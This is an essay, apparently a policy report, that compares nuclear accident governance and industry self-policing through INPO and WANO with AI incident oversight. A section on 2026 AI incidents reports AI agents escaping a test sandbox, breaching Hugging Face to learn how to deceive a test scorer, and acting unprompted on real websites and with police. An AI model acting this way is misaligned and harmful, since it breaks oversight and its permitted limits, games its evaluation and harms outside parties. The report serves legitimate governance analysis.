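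Companies covered by a government backstop will also press the government to keep the fees low, and a government that wants to win a technological race may agree. If it charges too little, taxpayers subsidize insurance that gives developers less reason to avoid accidents. The promise to pay would be worthless in a disaster that destroyed the state, so for that risk the fee would be a tax on dangerous training runs. Such a tax might still be useful, but a legislature could impose one without insuring anyone.

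Trout wants the programme to expire unless Congress renews it, and to shift more of the burden to companies over time. Price-Anderson shows that this can partly work. Federal cover for large reactors ended after 25 years, because by then there were 80 of them to support a pool, but the cap on liability has stayed in place past every expiry date. An AI programme would start with far fewer companies to take over the government's share, so Congress would do well to set in advance how much each developer must take on, and by when.

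## What the accidents showed about responsibility

Three accidents have wrecked the cores of five large power reactors: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. Early explanations blamed the control-room staff or, at Fukushima, the tsunami. Later inquiries also blamed designers, managers, regulators and ministries, partly because in all three cases somebody had known about the weakness beforehand.

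### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, as it should have. But a relief valve in the cooling circuit had opened to let off pressure and then stuck, so cooling water kept escaping. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the valve had been sent a signal to close.

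More than 100 alarms went off. One gauge suggested that the cooling circuit had too much water. The operators had been trained not to overfill it, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. The valve stayed open for over two hours. About half the core melted, though the reactor vessel and the containment held.

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and somebody noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer, Bert Dunn, warned his colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. The company discussed his memo but sent its customers no new instructions. The NRC also investigated the event but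 did not warn other plants about the operators' mistake. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, took his worries about Davis-Besse to two of the commissioners six days before the Three Mile Island accident.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It accepted that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but found their training, instructions and control room so poor that a similar accident was bound to happen eventually. It said that the NRC and the industry both needed to change their attitudes, above all the belief that the plants were already safe enough. The NRC had concentrated on the giant pipe breaks emphasized in its licensing rules and paid little attention to small leaks or to the operators. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners, but Carter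 kept them and gave their chairman more power.

The roughly two million people nearby received an average radiation dose about equal to a day or two of natural background. The commission expected no additional cancer deaths, or too few to detect, and considered mental stress the main health effect. In 1997 the epidemiologist Steven Wing argued that cancer rates downwind were consistent with doses much higher than the official estimates. A University of Pittsburgh team that followed more than 30,000 residents until 1998 found no consistent increase.

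After the accident, the NRC required better control-room instruments, more simulator training, and evacuation plans for everyone within about ten miles. New emergency procedures began with what operators could see, such as falling pressure, so they no longer had to diagnose the fault before responding. The utilities founded INPO the same year.

### Chernobyl

In a light-water reactor, overheating the water lowers the power. The Soviet RBMK design used at Chernobyl tended to do the opposite, because graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them. If the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons and the power rose.

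On 25 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor prepared to test whether the turbine, while slowing down, could power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. The regional grid controller needed the electricity and made them wait about nine hours, so a night shift that had not prepared for the test had to run it. The reactor's power then fell almost to zero. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to bring it back to even a fraction of the planned level. They had already disconnected the emergency cooling and blocked some automatic shutdown signals.

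At 1:23 a.m. the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button. Each control rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons, so as the rods went in, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core and increased the reaction there. The power surged within seconds, and explosions destroyed the reactor, which had no full containment building.

In 1983, during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, physicists had observed that inserting the control rods to shut down the reactor could increase its power. The designers informed other organisations and planned corrections, but did not make them before the accident. The operators at Chernobyl did not know that the shutdown button could have this effect. They had a rule about how many rods to leave in the core, but their instructions did not explain that breaking it might make an emergency shutdown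 dangerous.

Soviet officials told the IAEA in August 1986 that the operators had caused the Chernobyl accident by breaking the rules, and the IAEA's safety advisers largely accepted this. A Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in labour camps, but no court tried the reactor's designers. In 1992, with better information, the same advisers revised their account in a report called INSAG-7. INSAG-7 put much more weight on the reactor's design and found that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule at the time. It also blamed a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory bodies. The Soviet Union had set up a separate safety inspectorate only in 1983, and the inspectorate lacked the independence to overrule the ministries that built and ran the plants.

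Two workers died on the night of the accident, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Soviet authorities moved about 116,000 people that year and more than 200,000 later. Many children who drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine developed thyroid cancer. By 2005 doctors had recorded over 6,000 cases among people exposed when young, 15 of them fatal. Estimates of other cancer deaths vary widely, and nobody can trace most of these deaths to individuals.

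| Estimate | People included | Eventual cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments (2005) | About 600,000 of the most exposed | Up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization (2006) | The same people and about 5 million others in contaminated areas | Up to 9,000 |
| Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) | Europe, until 2065 | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) |
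| Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, for Green politicians (2006) | The whole world | 30,000 to 60,000 |

Much of the difference comes from how many people each estimate includes. Fairlie and Sumner added up everyone's doses and got about 600,000 person-sieverts. A sievert measures a dose by its likely harm, and most people receive two or three thousandths of one each year from natural sources. They assumed between 5 and 10 deaths for every 100 person-sieverts, so a tiny dose to each of millions of people counts as causing as many deaths as a larger dose to each of thousands, if the total dose is the same. Regulators make that assumption to be cautious, but researchers cannot confirm it at such low doses, and the UN's radiation committee declines to predict deaths this way.

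Soviet engineers later changed the control rods and fuel to make the other RBMK reactors easier to keep stable. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish plant detected the fallout. Within months, governments agreed a treaty on early notification of accidents. Operators founded WANO in 1989, and governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994.

### Fukushima

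The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant's connection to the grid. The three running reactors shut down and the backup generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site. These reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea, and most of the generators, much of the switchgear and some of the batteries were in basements. Without power, the operators could not remove the decay heat, and all three cores melted within four days. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept working, and the staff used it to save the two newest reactors.

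The plant's owner, TEPCO, had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its own engineers used a government earthquake forecast to calculate a possible height of 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the forecast and asked a professional society to study the question further. They told the regulator about the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

Japan's parliament set up its own commission of inquiry into the Fukushima accident, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. After interviewing more than 1,100 people, the commission called the accident man-made in 2012 and attributed it to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Regulatory capture is usually hard to prove, but the commission had good evidence of it. It found that by 2006 the regulator had known that a tsunami rising above the plant's ground level could cut off all power, and had not ordered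 TEPCO to do anything about it. In the 1990s, a safety panel had advised that plants need not prepare for a long power cut, and officials had asked the utilities to help write the justification. American regulators had also told their Japanese colleagues about precautions required in the United States after the 2001 terrorist attacks, some of which would have helped at Fukushima. The Japanese regulator did not pass them on to the utilities.

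Regulatory capture only partly explains the Fukushima accident, because a weak regulator allowed TEPCO to neglect the tsunami danger but did not force it to. Tohoku Electric, another private utility under the same regulator, had built its Onagawa plant nearly 15 metres above the sea, much higher than anyone required. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but enough equipment survived to cool all three reactors. Japanese courts nevertheless acquitted TEPCO's former executives of criminal negligence, ruling that they could not have foreseen such a wave with enough certainty to justify shutting the plant. The Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in 2025.

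Nobody died of radiation sickness from the Fukushima accident. The government has accepted one worker's fatal lung cancer as work-related, and the UN's radiation committee expects no detectable rise in cancer among the public. In 2012, John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated 130 eventual deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100, by including the effects of very small doses. The evacuation of about 150,000 people did more harm than the radiation. Dozens of hospital patients died during or soon after a chaotic move, and Fukushima prefecture attributes over 2,300 deaths to the stress and disrupted care that followed the disaster. Some of these deaths would have happened after the earthquake and tsunami anyway. Moving people away for years may have caused more loss of life than it prevented, so part of the responsibility lies with whoever planned, or failed to plan, the evacuation.

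In September 2012 Japan replaced its old regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Every reactor had to pass a new review before restarting. In 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time under the new rules, because it could not rule out an active fault under the second reactor at Tsuruga. In the United States, operators had to buy portable pumps and generators and store them where a single flood or earthquake would not destroy them all.

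### The near miss at Davis-Besse

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear power had a separate regulator (the NRC), resident inspectors and an industry body (INPO) that sent reviewers to plants. All of them missed the acid eating through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse until workers found the hole in March 2002. For years, staff had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and rust clogged an air monitor's filters so quickly that they sometimes changed them every other day. The owner repeatedly postponed cutting openings that would have let workers inspect and clean the lid properly. Yet the NRC's performance indicators for the plant were good.

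French engineers had found a leak through the same kind of tube at their Bugey plant in 1991, and EDF began replacing its reactor lids. American utilities and the NRC thought the cracks would develop slowly enough for inspections to manage them. The NRC's own review of Davis-Besse concluded that the agency, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on operating experience. The NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine, its largest ever, and in 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for its employees' false statements to the agency.

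### How often, and how deadly

Reactors worldwide have had 2.5 core meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, or 1.5 accidents if Fukushima counts as one. Both rates are above the NRC's benchmark of 1 per 10,000, but because there have been only three accidents, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4 per 10,000.

Both figures are averages, so they don't predict the risk at a particular plant. They combine a Soviet reactor that gained power as its water boiled with light-water reactors that lose it, and plants on exposed coasts with plants far inland. They also count a core melt inside a sound containment the same as Chernobyl. Operators changed their equipment and training after each accident, so the early record may be a poor guide to a reactor running today. The average is more useful for guarding against complacency. At 1.5 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a world fleet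 of 440 reactors would average one accident about every 15 years, and there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in any 15-year period. The years without an accident since 2011 are therefore weak evidence that reactors have become safer.

Nuclear power's death rate per unit of electricity is much more favourable. The following figures from Our World in Data, a research group based in Oxford, combine deaths from accidents and air pollution. A large reactor generates about eight terawatt-hours a year.

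| Source of electricity | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure counts 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima over roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours. Replacing the 433 with the highest estimate in the earlier table, 60,000, would raise the figure to about 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour, still less than a quarter of the figure for gas. Nuclear power therefore has a lower death rate than fossil fuels whoever is right about the effects of low radiation doses, but how it compares with wind and solar depends on that dispute. Death counts also leave out much of the harm from these accidents, including lost homes and abandoned land. Hydropower, like nuclear power, causes few deaths in ordinary operation but carries a small chance of disaster, and one dam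 failure in China in 1975 accounts for most of its deaths.

### Are such accidents normal?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had written a paper for Kemeny's commission, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Nuclear plants are complex, in that faults in separate parts can combine in ways nobody expects or can see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads quickly to the next, with little chance to stop it. Operators need freedom to use their own judgement on the spot because the plant is complex, but they also need to follow strict central procedures because it is tightly coupled, and Perrow thought no organisation could do both well. Adding safety devices might not help, because they make the plant more complex. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

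Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, asked instead why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, trained constantly, treated small faults as warnings and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. On a carrier, decisions followed rank in quiet periods but passed to whoever knew most in busy ones. If organisations can switch between the two in this way, Perrow's dilemma is not as hard as he thought.

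Each side has a weakness. The Berkeley group chose organisations that had done well so far, but Davis-Besse also looked good until workers cleaned the reactor lid and found the corrosion. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because a plant with no accidents may merely have been lucky. It also doesn't fit the record neatly. Three Mile Island was his main example, yet Dunn had described the fault and the operators' likely mistake a year in advance. Specialists also knew of the dangers at Chernobyl and Fukushima. Perrow is probably right that nobody can foresee every combination of failures, but preventing these three accidents only required somebody with authority to act on a warning.

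### Reporting what nearly happened

American operators have to report many faults that hurt nobody. Under the NRC's long-standing rules, they must telephone the agency within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of less urgent events. They normally send a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. The NRC publishes the report, which covers the causes, what the operator has done about them and any similar events at the plant.

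Since 1979 NRC analysts have used such reports to look for accident precursors, events that remove some of the protection against core damage. They take what failed as given and use PRA to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Suppose that outside power fails at the invented plant described earlier and both generators start. If the generators fail independently, the calculated chance of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 4 in 100,000. If one generator does not start, it is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It estimated the chance at about 1 in 5 for the Browns Ferry fire and about 6 in 1,000 for the combined faults at Davis-Besse in 2002.

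Incident reports let regulators learn between disasters, but only if people read them. After Three Mile Island, the NRC created an office to review them, then dissolved it in 1999 and moved its work elsewhere in the agency. It is impossible to say whether the old office would have noticed the pattern that led to the Davis-Besse incident.

### The AI incidents of 2026

AI developers had their own serious warning in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models on hacking problems when the models' agents, copies that work on their own, escaped the sealed test environment. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

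OpenAI also had warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the activity that led to the breach began in May, and that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the following day. OpenAI had both the early signs and the power to stop the test, whereas before Three Mile Island the warning had to pass from one company to another.

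#### Who investigated

No public body with legal powers led the first investigation. OpenAI wrote a 37-page report on itself, and Hugging Face published its own account, with more technical evidence. OpenAI had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). The most independent account came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI asked them to examine the agents' behaviour and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning.

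For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment from the company. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Many people had assumed that the aim was to steal the test answers, but the agents could already produce answers.

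The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation or its planned repairs. Kemeny's commission could subpoena witnesses, and it spent much of its effort examining what managers and regulators had known before the accident and why they had not acted. In August, nobody outside OpenAI had the access to answer the same question about OpenAI. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for companies to log such incidents systematically in late July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. METR also wanted independent researchers to investigate the worst incidents, or at least review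 the investigation.

State prosecutors have the power to compel answers. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) announced a joint demand by 15 states, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. California issued its own subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state claims the company has not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta called the breach one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory faces, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested these claims. A lawsuit may eventually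 bring out more documents than METR saw, but it gives the company a reason to say as little as possible in the meantime.

#### What OpenAI had to disclose

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, so outsiders cannot look up whether OpenAI filed one. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymized yearly summary. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

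The law may not have covered the breach. Most of its definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The part that fits best covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke the deception and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute each condition. The NRC's rules are much simpler to apply because an operator has to report a failed safety system even if it can't see how the failure could lead to a disaster.

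Federal agencies moved towards the nuclear approach in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website. In new guidance, three agencies define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. They also define near misses and ask companies to preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes these practices, which are voluntary. The White House's AI task force is considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

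One bill in Congress would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company does not offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. These exclusions would be bad to copy into any law, because the Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test, and an AI developer's most capable and least restricted models are often the ones it has not released.

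AI regulators could collect reports of near misses now, but they could not yet rate them as the NRC does. Estimating that an event had a 1 in 500 chance of leading to disaster requires a model of the remaining safeguards and how often each one fails. Regulators could still use the reports to see which controls fail repeatedly and whether several companies have the same problem.

Getting companies to be candid is harder because, as Hoefer observes, engineers can use a frank report to learn what to fix, but a plaintiff or prosecutor can also use it to show what the company knew and when. A bill introduced on 18 November would create an investigations board whose reviews assign no civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board would have no enforcement powers, so somebody else would have to make companies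 act on its findings. The NRC enforces rules and also encourages candour by usually not fining operators for minor faults that they find, report and correct themselves.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a company a reason not to look for incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company noticed only in late September. Under California's rule, the 15-day period for reporting an incident like that would not have started for about two months. The NRC's deadline for written reports also starts at discovery, but reactor licences require operators to test their safety equipment on a fixed schedule, which limits how long many faults can stay hidden. A reporting law for AI would need a similar requirement that companies monitor their models and review agents' actions within a set time.

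## Industry self-policing: how INPO and WANO work

American reactor owners have to report faults to the NRC, and they also tell one another about them through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They founded it in December 1979, two months after the Kemeny Commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every utility running or building a reactor had joined by the end of 1980.

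Before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had mostly kept to themselves. Officials told the political scientist Joseph Rees that each had behaved like an "independent barony". The phrase appears in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. Owners learned from the accident that they could lose their own plants because of someone else's mistake. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees traces the later transformation of nuclear safety to the accident and considers self-regulation a surprising success.

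The Price-Anderson Act also tied the owners together financially by making them one another's insurers, which is why Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls it a suicide pact. But in 1979 the liability pool could charge an owner at most $5 million per reactor, so the fear of losing public permission to run reactors at all was probably a stronger motive. The NRC was also considering stricter rules on how utilities organised and managed their plants, as the National Academies note, and this gave the industry a reason to act first. Joining was not entirely spontaneous either. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis, who used to run INPO, points to a single strong leader, William Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership compulsory.

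### Inside an evaluation

INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. *Changing Business as Usual* describes a team of about 20 people who spend two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up the results and reviewing them with INPO's president. A third of the team are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers from other companies who join for that one visit. As of 2011, INPO evaluated each site every two years.

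The evaluators watch crews handle simulated emergencies, follow maintenance jobs and check whether supervisors correct sloppy work. They avoid checklists, because a plant can satisfy a checklist without being well run. When they find a weakness, they describe it and its causes in writing, and the plant has to respond with a plan. INPO also looks at the company's headquarters, which the NRC seldom does.

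INPO then grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Around 2011, about 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or 4. Once a year, INPO's president reads out every grade in a private meeting with the chief executives of all the utilities (26 of them at the time). An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. At the dinner for all the guests, INPO names only the plants with a 1.

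This gives chief executives an unusual interest in the details of their nuclear plants. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about two of its coal units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

INPO also sends other plants reports on faults they should know about, after removing the name of the site. Nobody had passed on the warning from Davis-Besse in this way before Three Mile Island. Training is the one area where INPO does part of the NRC's job. INPO's Jeff Place explains how accreditation works in Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. Every six years, a five-person board with at least three members from outside the nuclear utilities decides whether to renew the accreditation of a utility's training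 programmes. The NRC checks each year that the process meets the NRC's training rule. Between 1979 and 1989 the industry's training staff grew eightfold while the number of reactors grew by two-thirds. Utilities had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

Only the company's chief executive and site managers receive the full assessment. INPO meets the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and tells the agency about serious problems at particular plants, but the public sees neither the reports nor the grades. Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents outsiders from telling a strict evaluation from a lenient one. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

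The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, can read the grades at INPO's office and charges less for plants with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, which none has ever tried to do. Membership costs little compared with what a reactor earns. INPO's budget for 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors then running. It paid its staff about what the industry would have paid them.

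### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant was getting worse and that its supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later they gave it a grade of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards there were "unacceptably low", and in April 1986 he met the company's two top executives privately. Evaluators returned that month and again in October, when they improved the grade to 4. The NRC was also pressing the company, and by its own account imposed a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for a series of operators' errors.

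Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers found operators asleep on duty, complained to managers without result, and went to the NRC, which ordered both reactors to shut down on 31 March 1987. The company's internal investigation later collected accounts of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one time when everyone there was asleep.

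INPO then set up a panel of five industry people to help with the recovery. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting the panel, and for a while refused to let INPO read the internal investigation. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote a 12-page letter to the chairman of a board committee. He called the operators' conduct an embarrassment "to the industry and to the nation", but blamed senior management for it, and pointed out that people at the plant had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to every director, the plant's co-owners, the insurer and the NRC.

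The company's president, John Austin (1988), sent the NRC its copy on 29 January with a note accepting responsibility. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. In March the company announced that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988).

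INPO had correctly identified bad management at Peach Bottom in 1984, but more than two years of private warnings did not get rid of it. The executives left only after the NRC had closed the reactors and Pate had sent his findings to people who could dismiss them. Giving up confidentiality was therefore partly responsible for INPO's greatest success, which people in the industry remember as the moment it proved its power. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown and describes a 5 as a grade that triggers one, but Pate's letter supports neither claim. He attributed the shutdown to the reports of sleeping operators, and the plant had received its 5 almost fifteen months before the NRC closed it.

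### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010. Utilities give INPO much of the credit. But running time measures productivity better than safety. Devanney, who thinks highly of INPO's early inspectors, also attributes much of the rise in the 1980s to growing demand for electricity after utilities had built too many plants.

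David and his colleagues studied a measure closer to safety, the risk that a reactor has to stop unexpectedly. More than 70% of unplanned outages in their data began with a scram, a rapid insertion of the control rods that puts heavy stress on equipment. Across 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants, the average length rose from 26 days in 1976–79 to 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91.

These averages can mislead, because reactors often stop again soon after restarting and the risk also depends on how recently the plant refuelled. The researchers therefore estimated a proportional hazards model, which in simplified form is

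risk on day *t* = *b*(*t*) × exp(*a* + adjustments).

Here *b*(*t*) is the pattern that all plants share as days pass after a restart, and *a* is a separate number for each plant in each period. The adjustments allow for refuelling, the length of the previous outage and a plant's first year of operation. If a plant's *a* fell by 0.7 from one period to the next, its risk would roughly halve, since exp(−0.7) is about 0.5. In the model, most of the improvement came after 1985 and was concentrated in plants that had performed badly before 1979. Most of the others did not improve significantly.

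INPO could explain that pattern, because it puts most pressure on weak plants and took years to gain authority. The NRC could explain it equally well, because it kept several badly run plants shut for years in the late 1980s, and David and colleagues say it led the post-accident safety drive. Operators were also gaining experience, and some plants with terrible records in the 1970s had probably been unlucky and would have looked better later anyway. Since every utility joined INPO at about the same time, there were no American plants outside it for comparison.

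A computer model can supply the missing comparison, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated how information passes through INPO and linked that simulation to an existing model of a utility. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the results showed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This makes the proposed mechanism more plausible, but it cannot show how much of the real improvement came from INPO, because the size of the effect depends on how quickly the utility in the model learns.

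Later changes of ownership provided a better experiment, though it tested the effect of ownership rather than of INPO. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to compete for customers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the rest, and found that safety improved after the sales. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, reports Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram's finding that the sold plants also ran much more of the time. The operators of both sold and unsold reactors belonged to INPO, so membership cannot explain the difference. A company that loses revenue whenever its reactor stops has reason to maintain it well, regardless of INPO.

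Rees bases his argument on how the industry behaved rather than on outage statistics. He says INPO created a shared morality among nuclear managers that made them ashamed to run a bad plant in front of their peers. Peach Bottom partly supports this, although shame worked slowly there. His book came out eight years before workers at Davis-Besse found a hole in the reactor lid that INPO's reviewers had missed. INPO probably helped, since before 1979 no other body had spread operating lessons or compared training across the whole industry, but nobody has managed to measure how much of the improvement it caused.

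### Why WANO has less leverage

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) applies the same idea to almost every power reactor in the world. It works through regional centres, and INPO runs the one in Atlanta. INPO is ten years older than WANO and has more staff and money for its size. Place says INPO has been helping WANO adopt the kind of continuous monitoring American plants already have.

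WANO's members have much less in common than INPO's. They answer to dozens of national regulators, so WANO has no single agency to alert. Many are state-owned. They have no shared insurer to raise their premiums, and an operator in one country does not owe money after an accident in another. Their reputations are only partly connected. Fukushima led Germany to abandon nuclear power, while China kept building reactors. TEPCO had been a WANO member for more than 20 years when its reactors melted down. Politics can also disrupt the peer groups, as when several utilities moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one after Russia invaded Ukraine.

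### Conditions that are hard to copy

Ellis argued in his lecture that INPO works, and that nobody can replicate it, because American utilities had been through one crisis together, mostly served separate regions, ran essentially the same technology and had no secrets to protect. They also shared an insurer, and the NRC could close a plant whose operator ignored its peers.

Regional monopoly may matter less than Ellis suggests. The reactors that utilities sold into competitive markets stayed in INPO, and their safety improved. Their owners competed to sell electricity, but customers cannot tell one company's electricity from another's, and the owners bought most of their technology from the same few vendors, so telling a rival how to maintain a pump gave away very little competitive advantage. Competition harms this kind of cooperation more when companies would have to reveal what makes their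 products better.

The regulator is harder to do without. After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies created a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its American members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. The programme then had no outside inspections and rarely punished members. From 2004, the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess much of their own risk. Its chairman ended the scheme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed".

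The oil-spill commission still recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling, as a supplement to regulation. It warned against putting the new body inside the American Petroleum Institute, because the Institute lobbies for the industry and had opposed stricter safety rules. In 2011 the Institute itself set up the Center for Offshore Safety.

### The start-ups stay outside

It is not yet clear whether new reactor companies in the United States will join INPO. Dozens want to build new kinds of reactor, and most have never built one. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because it did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris,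 a former NRC official, thought that newcomers saw INPO as more red tape because they had not yet experienced its benefits.

Some of this reluctance is reasonable. Many of the companies have only designs, and INPO's methods come from running large reactors. Place told Gallier that developers also want to protect their intellectual property, so INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements with them. Insurers may eventually push developers to join INPO. But reactors of less than 100 megawatts do not belong to the liability pool, so many of these companies will lack one of the financial ties that the older owners have.

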